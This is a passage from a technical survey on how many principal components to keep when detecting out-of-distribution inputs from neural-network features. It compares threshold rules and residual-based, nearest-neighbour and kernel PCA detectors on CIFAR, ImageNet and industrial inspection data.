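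A very strong component can hide weaker ones, an effect Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling spreads the strong component's variance over the columns as if it were noise, which raises the threshold for later components. In the case above with 512 features and 1,000 vectors, a shared factor that adds variance 1 to every feature doubles the noise threshold from 2.94 to 5.89, so a second component with an eigenvalue of 4 is no longer kept. Shadowing is likely to affect classifier features, because a few directions often carry most of their variance.

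Dobriban and Owen replace the simulation with a calculated threshold and subtract each accepted component before testing the next. The subtraction counters shadowing but can lead to keeping too many components, so they also propose a stricter threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the existing versions, including the one with subtraction, are still sensitive to large signals.

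Minka (2000), in *Automatic Choice of Dimensionality for PCA*, treats PCA as a density model in which m directions each have their own variance and the other d − m share one noise variance. For each m, Minka approximates the probability of the training data, averaged over all possible directions and variances, and keeps the m with the highest probability. The averaging penalises needless components, because a more flexible model spreads its probability over more possible datasets. If the example's eigenvalues are the true variances, the method chooses six components given enough data, because the last two variances are equal and count as noise.

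Minka's method is guaranteed to find the correct number of components only if the noise variances are equal. Network features usually have eigenvalues that decline gradually, without a flat tail. As the training set grows, the method counts ever smaller differences between eigenvalues as signal, so m, the number of components it selects, keeps rising.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, ask which components to keep in order to recover a low-rank table of numbers from a noisy copy. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every entry and β = d/N is at most 1, the threshold for a singular value is

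√N × σ × √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) ).

For a square table, the last factor is 4/√3. With 512 features and 50,000 vectors, the formula amounts to keeping eigenvalues above 2.06σ², although noise alone reaches only about 1.21σ². The threshold is higher because a direction can contain real signal and still make the reconstruction worse. When N is much larger than d, keeping a direction adds an error of σ² from its noise, while dropping it adds an error equal to the signal's variance. Keeping it reduces the error only if the signal's variance exceeds σ², so its total eigenvalue must be above 2σ².

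If σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate the threshold from the median singular value, assuming that most components are noise. In the example, we keep five components if we know the noise variance is 1. If we use the median, which falls between the components with eigenvalues 6 and 3, the eigenvalue threshold rises to about 9 and we keep only three.

| Rule | Components kept | Assumed for the example |
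|---|---|---|
| 95% of the variance | 5 | |
| 99% of the variance | 7 | |
| 99.5% of the variance | 8 | |
| ReMaD | 5 | Eigenvalues are those of the within-class covariance |
| Classes minus one | 2 | Three classes |
| Parallel analysis | 2 | Eight features of equal variance, many vectors |
| Minka's rule | 6 | Eigenvalues are the true variances, many vectors |
| Gavish and Donoho, known noise | 5 | Noise variance 1, many vectors |
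| Gavish and Donoho, estimated noise | 3 | Many vectors |

### Describing the ID data and detecting anomalies

The rules disagree partly because they were designed for different purposes. Dobriban and Owen note that the best number of components for removing noise can be much smaller than the true number of signal directions, and that finding interpretable factors or removing correlations may require other numbers. But all the rules above use only ID data, so they measure how well m components describe or classify that data, and they can't predict which directions an unfamiliar input will deviate in, however much ID data is available.

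*Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score* (2019) uses a rule that is closer to what a density-based detector needs. It chooses m by cross-validation, scoring held-out vectors by their negative log density under a PCA model. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and the paper suggests that minimising it could better balance false and true alarms. Low scores on held-out ID data do help with false alarms, but they don't show how anomalies will score. The density also has to cover all d features, including the noise in the discarded directions, because densities fitted only to the m retained numbers are defined over a different space for each m and can't be compared.

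Variance can be a misleading guide to which components help detection. *SSD* (2021) measured how well each principal direction alone separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and found that the directions with the highest eigenvalues separated them least. By contrast, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) tried between 2 and 256 components on medical scans and found that two were enough for an AUROC of 90%.

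Janiak and colleagues found similar differences between networks on one ID set, ImageNet. They recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only the highest-variance directions, and then only the lowest-variance ones. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum, so no fixed share of the variance would suit all the networks. A vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions.

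Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, tested ID-only rules against detection results. Their data were photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product and texture, with scratches, dents and other defects as the anomalies. They kept the lowest-variance directions instead of the highest, and computed the AUROC for every possible number of them at each of nine stages of a pre-trained network. The AUROC was often highest when they kept only some of the directions.

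None of the rules that use only in-distribution data reliably found the best number of components. A rule based on the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues followed the AUROC curve well for tiles and zippers, but tended to keep too many directions for carpets and grids. A rule that tested whether the whitened features were Gaussian came close for carpets and tiles, but was far off for the other categories. Jiang and colleagues dismissed accumulated eigenvalues, which the share-of-variance rule relies on, as a very rough signal.

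Synthetic anomalies worked better. Jiang and colleagues added synthetic defects to normal photographs and calculated how much each defect raised the score at every number of directions. For hazelnuts, they found that the rate of change in this increase, as the number of directions varied, followed the AUROC curve well at several stages of the network. The approach needs no real anomalies, but it assumes that synthetic defects affect the features much as real ones do. This is easier to achieve for scratches on a hazelnut than for unknown objects in a street.

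### Choosing m on OOD examples

The remaining option is to compute the AUROC on OOD examples for many values of m and keep the best. This measures detection directly, and is legitimate if the examples are separate from the test set. If they are the test anomalies, the reported AUROC is too high.

Reporting the best result from several values of m can inflate AUROC by chance. Suppose eight values of m all have a true AUROC of 80%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the eight measurements will average 81.4%. Real errors are correlated because every setting uses the same test images. With a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation is 0.7 points. This would be enough to make PCA look useful when it does nothing, because the full-feature detector has only one setting and does not benefit from this selection. Many of the gains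 in the ReMaD table are about this size or smaller, although ReMaD chooses m without OOD data.

A larger test set reduces the chance error, but m still becomes fitted to one kind of anomaly. In the eight-component example, suppose the test anomalies deviate only along the second component. A Mahalanobis score detects them best at m = 2, because further components would only add irrelevant variation. With m = 2, the detector can't detect inputs that deviate only along the eighth component, and this failure wouldn't show up in the test results.

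Janiak and colleagues provide related evidence from a different setting, the exponent β, which controls how strongly they normalise feature lengths. They searched from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and the best value varied widely between OOD sets and between networks. They report the value that minimises FPR95 on a test set, which they call the oracle, separately from the value they choose using ID data alone. The two values do not always match. An oracle result is useful as an upper limit, provided authors label it as one.

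A fair test of PCA would take the following steps:

1. Fix the rule for m, including any constants, before looking at the test results. A hand-set threshold counts as fixed only if its authors did not adjust it after seeing them.
2. If m needs tuning, tune it on kinds of anomaly that do not appear in the test. OpenOOD's validation set serves this purpose. With several kinds available, researchers can leave out each kind in turn, tune on the rest and test on the one left out.
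3. Give the full-feature detector the same opportunities, for example by tuning its shrinkage or its neighbour rank k on the same validation data.
4. Report the result at every value of m, up to and including d, separately for each OOD set.

The last step shows whether a gain holds over a wide range of m or only at one favourable value. Linderman and colleagues published such curves for ImageNet-1K, with separate panels for near-OOD detection, far-OOD detection and ID classification. Classification accuracy levelled off at around 256 components, a higher m than for OOD detection with full class covariances. The curves also show that the ranking of the densities can depend on m. Keeping only each class's variance along each direction beat the tied covariance at every m on near-OOD images, but only at low m on far-OOD images. A far-OOD comparison at a single m could therefore have favoured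 either density.

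## Anomalies that show up in the discarded directions

Keeping the m highest-variance components helps a detector only if OOD inputs deviate mainly in those directions. Researchers have measured where OOD inputs deviate and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Signal in the leading directions

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 640 features on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. They split the class-based Mahalanobis distance into one term per principal direction of the tied covariance. In the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, OOD images were on average clearly farther than ID images. In the other 520, OOD and ID images were on average about equally far. Those 520 terms made up most of the total distance, which had an AUROC of only 74.98%.

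With the distance computed from the leading directions alone, AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions and fell as more were added. Removing the leading directions from the full set also lowered AUROC. The 79.72% is an upper limit for truncation on this pair, because the best number of directions was chosen using the OOD test images.

Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, which subtracts the squared distance to the overall mean from the squared distance to the nearest class mean. It needs no choice of m, because directions in which the class means coincide cancel out. Apart from constants, the difference is a log-likelihood ratio between a single Gaussian fitted without labels and the class model. The score reached 81.08% on the same pair, slightly above the best truncation's result.

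A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how uninformative directions can hide a strong signal. Two classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first of 1,024 directions, a mean of 0 in all the others, and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The OOD inputs are centred on −3 and +3 in the first direction, eight standard deviations from the nearer class, so that direction alone separates them perfectly. But over all 1,024 directions, the squared distance averages 1,024 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 45, and only 64 more for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 48. These figures imply an AUROC of about 83%. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%, which rose to 100% when they used the relative distance.

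Its advantage on real data depended on how the network had been trained.

| ID set against OOD set | Network | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| DNA of known against unknown bacteria | Small network trained on the known bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pre-trained only | 67.19% | 79.91% |
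| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | The same transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.42% | 93.09% |

Fine-tuning the transformer on the ID classes raised the ordinary Mahalanobis score by 27 points and left the relative distance with no advantage. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that ID and OOD inputs share. On the bacteria data, however, the ordinary score's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as training on the ID classes continued, even though classification accuracy rose.

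### Signal in the trailing directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi reached the opposite conclusion with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as OOD. They computed the Mahalanobis score from different subsets of a ResNet's 512 components, using either class means or a single Gaussian that ignores the classes.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Class means, all 512 components | 93.92% |
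| Class means, components 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Class means, components 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Single Gaussian, all 512 components | 93.92% |
| Single Gaussian, components 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33% |

The 93.94% detection result is the most telling because it comes from the same 503 components of the total covariance that gave only 20.5% accuracy in classifying CIFAR-10. Directions that are nearly useless for telling the classes apart were therefore enough to detect house numbers. The 88.09% result isn't comparable with the classification test in this way, because it uses the nine leading components of the within-class covariance. Those components also held plenty of signal, so PCA would have made this detector worse but not useless.

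Industrial inspection provides stronger evidence that the trailing directions help reveal anomalies. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) fitted one Gaussian to the features of defect-free images from MVTec, the product photographs that Jiang and colleagues also used. The features came from networks trained only on ImageNet. At one stage of EfficientNet-B4, Euclidean distance from the mean had an average AUROC of 82.9%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised this to 85.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.7%. All three scores use the same features and mean, so the gain comes entirely from how the distance weights the directions.

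Rippel and colleagues found that the components with little variance in normal images were the crucial ones for detecting defects. Fitting the Gaussian to these alone gave a smaller model that detected defects about as well. Keeping only the high-variance components reduced false alarms at a threshold derived from the Gaussian assumption, but also reduced detection.

Later work on inspection, including that of Jiang and colleagues, deliberately keeps the smallest components. *A Contrario multi-scale anomaly detection method for industrial quality inspection* (2022) explains this choice by noting that the first components encode global properties such as colour and texture, which vary among good samples. In one example, a defect was very hard to see in any of five raw images but stood out in the last three components. This method runs PCA on the images instead of a network's features, but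 the same reasoning applies to features.

Elrawy, Abdelhamid and Mohamed (2013), in *IDS IN TELECOMMUNICATION NETWORK USING PCA*, also used both ends of the spectrum to detect attacks on computer networks. They computed one partial Mahalanobis score from the leading components and another from the trailing ones, and raised an alarm if either exceeded its own threshold. The leading score picks up extreme values that still follow the usual correlations between features, while the trailing score picks up connections that break those correlations. The share of attacks caught rose from 92.9% to 96.3%, and the false alarm rate from 9.5% to 25.0%, when they went from six features and three leading components to ten features, three leading components and two trailing ones. Because the features and the components changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate what the trailing components contributed.

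### Near-OOD and far-OOD as an explanation

Near-OOD images may deviate in the leading directions and far-OOD images in the trailing ones. In a network trained to classify the ID set, the high-variance directions capture differences between kinds of object. An unfamiliar object differs from the ID classes in similar ways, whereas an image of a house number may differ in ways the classifier has learned to suppress.

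Some of the evidence is consistent with anomalies showing up in the discarded directions. The single Gaussian that ignores classes did as well as class means on house numbers, but Ren and colleagues found that it reached only 52.88% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) splits a feature vector into a part that is decisive for classification and a part that is insignificant. On far-OOD data, a score computed from the decisive part alone did much worse than the same score on the full features, so the insignificant part contained signal that the detector needed.

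Other evidence doesn't fit. A scratch on a hazelnut shows up in the trailing directions, even though a scratched hazelnut looks far more like a good one than a CIFAR-10 truck looks like anything in CIFAR-100. *SSD* found the highest-variance directions least useful on a near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Janiak and colleagues found that the useful directions varied between networks even when the ID set was always ImageNet.

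A better explanation has to include what the network was trained to do. The inspection networks never learned to distinguish good hazelnuts from bad ones, so their leading directions describe what varies most among good hazelnuts. The networks in *SSD* learned their features mainly without class labels. Only Ren and colleagues used a network that had learned the ID classes from labels and tested it on OOD images from new classes of the same sort. The 100 class means of CIFAR-100 span at most 99 directions, a number between their best cut-off of 76 and the 120 directions where they saw a difference. This is suggestive, but one pair of datasets can't establish the rule.

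Even where the near-OOD signal lies in class-related directions, one shared set of components may not capture it. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) gives each ImageNet class its own 16-dimensional subspace and its own covariance, and adds the resulting score to a length-normalised Mahalanobis score. Random subspaces produced no near-OOD gain, and well-chosen subspaces with a tied covariance produced little gain on a ResNet-50. The best subspaces came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the features so that only a few units are active at once. PCA within each class came within 1.91 AUROC points of the best subspace on each of seven networks.

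### Reconstruction error

If a detector needs PCA for its density but anomalies may lie in the discarded directions, it can score those directions separately. The simplest score is the PCA reconstruction error,

e(z) = ‖(I − UₘUₘᵀ)(z − μ)‖.

In the earlier worked example, truncation placed point B exactly on the mean. Its reconstruction error is 0.5, compared with a root-mean-square value of 0.1 for ID inputs, so it is easy to detect again.

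Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, introduced the reconstruction-error score to catch inputs that lie far from the retained subspace but get a high likelihood from a density fitted after PCA. The likelihood measures how unusual an input is within the subspace, while the reconstruction error measures the input's distance from it.

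The subspace can be fitted to all the training features at once or separately to each class. Suppose class A is centred on (0, 0, 0) and varies only along the first axis, while class B is centred on (10, 0, 0) and varies only along the second. A global subspace must contain both axes, so an input at (0, 5, 0) has a reconstruction error of 0. With per-class subspaces, its error is 5 for class A and 10 for class B, so the detector can flag it. Per-class subspaces require labels and enough images of each class to find its directions.

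Ndiour and colleagues compared the full Mahalanobis score, the log-likelihood after PCA and the reconstruction error at three depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the three AUROCs in per cent, in that order.

| Depth | SVHN as OOD | LSUN as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost layer | 95.2 / 95.0 / 96.7 | 95.1 / 95.5 / 95.3 |
| One layer further in | 86.4 / 88.8 / 48.5 | 72.5 / 86.0 / 65.2 |
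| Two layers further in | 94.6 / 94.5 / 77.2 | 98.8 / 99.4 / 95.3 |

Reconstruction error was narrowly the best score on SVHN house numbers at the outermost layer but did worse than chance one layer further in. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, it beat the other two scores on SVHN at the two innermost of four layers but lost to the log-likelihood at the two outer ones. The score was unreliable across layers even though Ndiour and colleagues chose the PCA settings using a separate set of OOD images. Non-linear reductions improved the score considerably in the worst cases.

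Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain one way that it fails. They write the reconstruction error as

e(z) = ‖z − μ‖ × sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the centred feature vector and its projection onto the retained subspace. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 256 of 2,048 components retained, the angle was larger for OOD images, as one would hope. But the centred feature vectors of OOD images were also shorter, and the two effects roughly cancelled. For example, an ID vector of length 20 at an angle of 30° has a reconstruction error of 10, and an OOD vector of length 14 at 45° has one of 9.9.

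Guan and colleagues' regularised error divides e(z) by the length of the original feature vector, ‖z‖. If ‖z‖ is proportional to the centred length, the scores in the example become 0.50 and 0.71 (times a common factor), and the OOD input scores higher. They still describe the separation as weak and use the regularised error only alongside another score.

The reconstruction error also weights all discarded directions equally, however much the ID features vary along them. *MaRS* (2026) instead applies a Mahalanobis distance to the residuals. With MIDOG's breast-cancer tissue images as ID and FNAC2019, a set of cell images, as OOD, fewer than a third of the residual's principal directions accounted for over 90% of its variance. The OOD deviations, measured relative to those of ID images, were on average 1.64 times as large in the remaining low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.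 Because the reconstruction error is an unweighted length, these low-variance directions have very little influence on it.

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID variance is concentrated in the first few principal components of the ID data, while OOD images tend to occupy lower-variance regions. PCA guarantees the first part because it chooses those components to maximise ID variance. It is more useful to compare how much OOD images and held-out ID images deviate in each direction.

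### Combining the residual with the classifier's outputs

The residual says nothing about which class an input resembles. A classifier's logits, the raw outputs it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities, contain exactly this information but miss deviations that the output layer ignores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two by treating the residual as evidence for an extra, imaginary class. Their method has four steps:

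1. Move the origin of the feature space to a point where the output layer needs no bias term, and find the m leading directions of the training features around that origin.
2. Compute the length of the residual for each of a sample of training images, and set a constant α equal to the average largest logit divided by the average residual length.
3. For a new input, multiply its residual length by α. This is the virtual logit.
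4. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and convert them all to probabilities. The probability of the imaginary class is the OOD score.

This score ranks inputs in the same order as

α × residual length − log(sum over classes of exp(logit)).

The second term, with its minus sign, is the energy score, an established OOD score that uses only the logits. Either a large residual or a low log-sum can flag an input as OOD. Suppose the average largest logit is 12 and the average residual length is 3, so α = 4. A typical ID input then scores about 4 × 3 − 12 = 0. An input with a residual of 4.5 and an equally confident classification scores 4 × 4.5 − 12 = 6, and one with an ordinary residual but a log-sum of only 7 scores 4 × 3 − 7 = 5.

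With ImageNet as ID and the BiT network, ViM averaged 90.91% AUROC over four OOD sets, compared with 86.62% for the best alternative. Wang and colleagues found that the residual alone was weaker on iNaturalist, whose plants and animals require fine distinctions between classes, than on textures. ViM's combined score can still be uneven in this way on some networks. In Guan and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests, its FPR95 was 14.95% on Textures and 68.86% on iNaturalist. Its average over four sets was 61.81%, slightly worse than the 58.41% of the energy score alone.

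Guan and colleagues instead multiply the log-sum of the logits by one minus their regularised error. This lowered the energy score's average FPR95 on the same network from 58.41% to 49.50%. It also lowered the average for ReAct, a version of the energy score that first caps unusually large feature values, from 31.43% to 18.66%, with the largest improvement on Textures, from 47.30% to 18.67%. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, however, the average FPR95 rose from 24.71% to 25.19% for the energy score and from 25.90% to 27.49% for ReAct.

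### A subspace trained with example outliers

The methods so far take the subspace from ID data and leave the network unchanged. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026), Shen, Fang and colleagues train both the subspace and the network using example outliers. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for ID features and another for outlier features while fine-tuning the whole network. The training objective rewards low reconstruction error in an input's own subspace, penalises low error in the other, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. With the sign used here, the OOD score is the squared reconstruction error in the ID subspace minus that in the outlier subspace.

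| ID set and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary PCA reconstruction error | 69.84% | 74.82% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training with outliers | 13.76% | 97.53% |
| CIFAR-10, RecOE | 4.36% | 98.68% |
| ImageNet-1K, ordinary PCA reconstruction error | 84.36% | 57.44% |
| ImageNet-1K, standard training with outliers | 61.94% | 81.58% |
| ImageNet-1K, RecOE | 36.32% | 91.06% |

The outlier subspace contributed less than one would expect from the design, and fine-tuning the network mattered more. On ImageNet, a version trained and tested with only the ID subspace reached an FPR95 of 38.18%. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and trained only the two subspaces, FPR95 rose to 46.78%, close to the 49.54% of the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, which requires no outliers.

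On near-OOD images, RecOE had a much lower FPR95 than the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, at 41.18% against 71.16%. On far-OOD images it was slightly worse, at 31.46% against 27.93%. Training can therefore make a residual useful for detecting near-OOD images. The example outliers may explain part of the result, because they came from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many categories related to the ID classes. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a better FPR95 than standard outlier training, at 63.57% against 69.17%, but a worse AUROC, at 80.78% against 85.78%.

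### D-KNN

A nearest-neighbour detector can use both subspaces without any retraining. In February 2026, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, proposed D-KNN, which runs one search in the retained directions and another in the discarded ones. It works as follows:

1. Scale every training feature vector to length one, compute the mean μ, and run PCA. Keep nine components for CIFAR-10 (one fewer than the number of classes), or enough for 95% of the variance for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
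2. Make two versions of each vector. For the principal version, subtract μ, keep only the part in the retained directions, add μ back and scale the result to length one. For the residual version, do the same with the discarded directions.
3. Store the two sets of vectors separately. For each training vector, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in each set, leaving out the vector itself. Record the mean and standard deviation of these distances for each set.
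4. For a new input, make both versions and find the two k-th neighbour distances. Subtract the recorded mean from each and divide by the recorded standard deviation.
5. Compute the OOD score as α × (principal score) + (1 − α) × (residual score), with α = 0.5.

The rescaling in step 4 lets small residual distances affect the combined score. Suppose ID inputs have a mean principal distance of 0.30 (standard deviation 0.05) and a mean residual distance of 0.05 (standard deviation 0.01), while an OOD input has a principal distance of 0.30 and a residual distance of 0.12. If both distances refer to the same neighbour, the OOD input's combined Euclidean distance is 0.323. A typical ID input's is 0.304, so the difference is well within the normal variation. After rescaling, the OOD input's principal score is 0 and its residual score is 7, giving an average of 3.5, which few ID inputs would reach.

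#### The neural-collapse argument

Peng and colleagues justify the method with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. Nearly all the variance then lies in the directions that separate the classes, of which there are at most K − 1 for K classes. The retained variance was 28 times the discarded variance for their CIFAR-10 network and 490 times for CIFAR-100. A 95% rule would give a ratio of about 19, so the second figure presumably refers to a larger m than the detector used. Peng and colleagues argue that a deviation in the discarded directions is too small to affect a distance dominated by the retained ones.

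This argument conflates variance between classes with variance within a class. The ratio is large because the classes lie far apart, but a nearest-neighbour search mostly compares an input with members of a single class. If collapse were complete, an ID input would coincide with its neighbours and its kNN distance would be zero. Plain kNN would then also detect any residual deviation, however small. The problem arises only when collapse is incomplete and inputs of the same class still vary in the principal directions, as in the numerical example.

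Their formal result has a similar limitation. It proves that detection errors vanish as the spread of ID scores goes to zero, provided that the average ID and OOD scores stay more than a fixed amount apart. This condition assumes that OOD inputs do not collapse along with the ID ones. If the condition holds for the unscaled kNN distance, the same proof applies to plain kNN, so the result gives no reason to prefer two searches over one.

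#### Results on CIFAR-100

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Each cell below gives FPR95 (%) for plain kNN → D-KNN, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and LSUN and iSUN contain scenes.

| OOD set | WideResNet-28-10 | DenseNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.3 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 5.5 | 83.5 → 54.9 |
| EMNIST | 23.0 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 5.0 | 66.8 → 45.5 |
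| SVHN | 42.1 → 32.0 | 17.5 → 25.1 | 54.8 → 61.7 |
| Textures | 41.0 → 35.6 | 24.3 → 23.1 | 63.0 → 63.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 56.2 → 51.3 | 31.4 → 21.8 | 71.4 → 67.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 29.4 → 29.9 | 47.3 → 21.2 | 70.5 → 71.2 |
| iSUN | 34.4 → 33.8 | 39.7 → 21.3 | 69.6 → 71.9 |
| Average | 36.8 → 26.7 | 23.4 → 17.6 | 68.5 → 62.3 |

MNIST and EMNIST account for about 70% of D-KNN's improvement over plain kNN on the WideResNet, Peng and colleagues' main example. Over the other five sets, the average falls only from 40.6% to 36.5%. With the same network, the energy score was already excellent on the two handwriting sets, at 0.01% and 1.6%. On those sets, D-KNN therefore fixes a weakness of plain kNN that not all detectors share.

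The DenseNet shows the reverse pattern. Plain kNN already detected handwriting well, D-KNN did slightly worse on it, and the large gains came from scenes. D-KNN does better on average on all three networks, but the kind of image that benefits varies by network. This doesn't support the idea that anomalies show up in the residual particularly for simple images. None of the seven sets is near-OOD for CIFAR-100.

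#### ImageNet and image noise

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 over seven OOD sets fell from 57.1% to 54.6%. Nearly all of the drop came from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0%. The average over the other six sets fell by only 0.3 points. FPR95 rose from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to be hard to detect, and from 11.9% to 15.9% on Textures. It fell by two points on NINCO, the only near-OOD set from OpenOOD among the seven. D-KNN had the best average AUROC, at 85.2%, but ReAct had a lower average FPR95, at 53.6%, so Peng and colleagues' description of D-KNN's average as the best is true only for AUROC.

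D-KNN was also tested on detecting a faulty camera, using CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and other damage as the OOD sets. According to the abstract, D-KNN raised AUROC on Gaussian noise "from a baseline of 79.7% to 94.9%", where the baseline is the classifier's top class probability. Plain kNN already reached 93.4%, so searching the two subspaces separately added 1.5 points. Over all seven kinds of damage, FPR95 fell from 47.7% to 44.5%. Under OpenOOD's definition, a noisy picture of a known class is still ID, so flagging it would count as a false alarm.

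#### What the principal part achieves alone

The D-KNN setting most relevant to a detector that applies PCA and then a nearest-neighbour search is α = 1, which ignores the residual completely. Peng and colleagues varied α and found that performance followed an inverted U on several datasets, peaking at α between 0.4 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 0.7 for ImageNet. A mixture of the principal and residual parts therefore worked better than either part alone. Peng and colleagues interpret the ImageNet range as a shift towards the residual, but α multiplies the principal score in their formula, so the shift is towards the principal part.

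The curve shows that discarding the residual loses information, but it doesn't show that kNN after PCA is worse than kNN on the full features. Full-feature kNN doesn't correspond to any value of α, because it adds the squared distances without rescaling them and searches for one set of neighbours instead of two. The tables compare full-feature kNN only with the equal mixture.

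## Kernel PCA as a non-linear reduction

Ordinary PCA keeps a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane through the ID mean. This can fail when the ID features lie on a curved surface.

Suppose the ID inputs have two features, x and y, and lie evenly around a ring of radius 1 centred on the origin. Their mean is the origin, and both eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.5. An OOD input at the origin has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every ID input has a squared distance of 2, so the OOD input looks more typical than any ID input. Its reconstruction error is also 0, whichever component PCA keeps.

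A third feature, x² + y², fixes this. It equals 1 for every ID input and 0 at the origin. PCA on the three features gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Keeping the first two components gives a reconstruction error of 0 for ID inputs and 1 for the origin. The retained subspace is still flat, but only the points on the ring in the original plane map onto it. A kNN score doesn't need the extra feature, because the origin is at distance 1 from every ID input.

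### Replacing the kernel matrix with an explicit map

Kernel PCA generalises this trick. It applies a non-linear map Φ to every feature vector and runs PCA on the results. The classic version never computes Φ. It uses a kernel, a function k(z₁, z₂) that equals the inner product of Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂), and finds the components from the N × N matrix of kernel values between training vectors. Φ can then have infinitely many coordinates, as it does for the Gaussian kernel

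k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²),

where γ sets the kernel's width (a larger γ makes it narrower). For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the matrix would have 1.6 trillion entries and take up 6.6 terabytes. The detector would also have to compare each new input with every training vector, as kNN does.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues avoided the matrix by using random Fourier features. These are M explicit coordinates,

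√(2/M) × cos(ωᵢᵀz + uᵢ), for i = 1 to M,

where each ωᵢ is a random Gaussian vector with variance 2γ per coordinate and each uᵢ is a random angle. Averaged over the random draws, the inner product of two mapped vectors is exactly the Gaussian kernel. PCA then needs only an M × M covariance matrix, however large N is. The detector works as follows:

1. Divide each feature vector by its length.
2. Apply the random Fourier map, with M = 2,048 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and M = 4,096 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.
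3. Run PCA on the mapped training vectors and keep the top m components.
4. Score a new input by its reconstruction error in the mapped space.

The map increases the number of features (from 512 to 2,048 for the ResNet-18), so all the reduction happens in the PCA step.

This score is closely related to a density estimate. If m = 0, the squared error is a constant minus twice the average kernel value between the input and the training vectors. This gives the same ranking as a kernel density estimate, which sums Gaussians centred on the training vectors. Retaining components removes from the error the deviations that are common among ID inputs.

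Step 1 also prevents the detector from flagging an input that differs from ID inputs only in length. In the ring example, step 1 would move an input at (0.5, 0) back onto the ring.

### Accuracy against linear PCA and kNN

The table gives the FPR95 (%) that Fang and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 with standard training on ImageNet. SUN and Places contain scenes.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
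|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 95.46 | 97.98 | 97.99 | 46.22 | 84.41 |
| Normalising, then linear PCA | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 |
| Normalising, Fourier map, then PCA | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 |
| kNN | 59.00 | 68.82 | 76.28 | 11.77 | 53.97 |

Dividing each vector by its length accounts for 26 points of the 36-point improvement over linear PCA. The Gaussian kernel adds the other 10, which is enough to overtake kNN. Differences in length therefore explain more of linear PCA's failure than curvature does. Results on CIFAR-10 follow the same order, with 37.78% for linear PCA on normalised vectors, 30.77% for kNN and 27.34% for the Fourier version.

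The kernel matters less for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss. Normalisation and linear PCA gave 35.47%, better than kNN's 38.47%, and the Fourier map lowered this to 32.11%. None of these OOD sets is among OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, so the comparison covers only the easier kind of detection.

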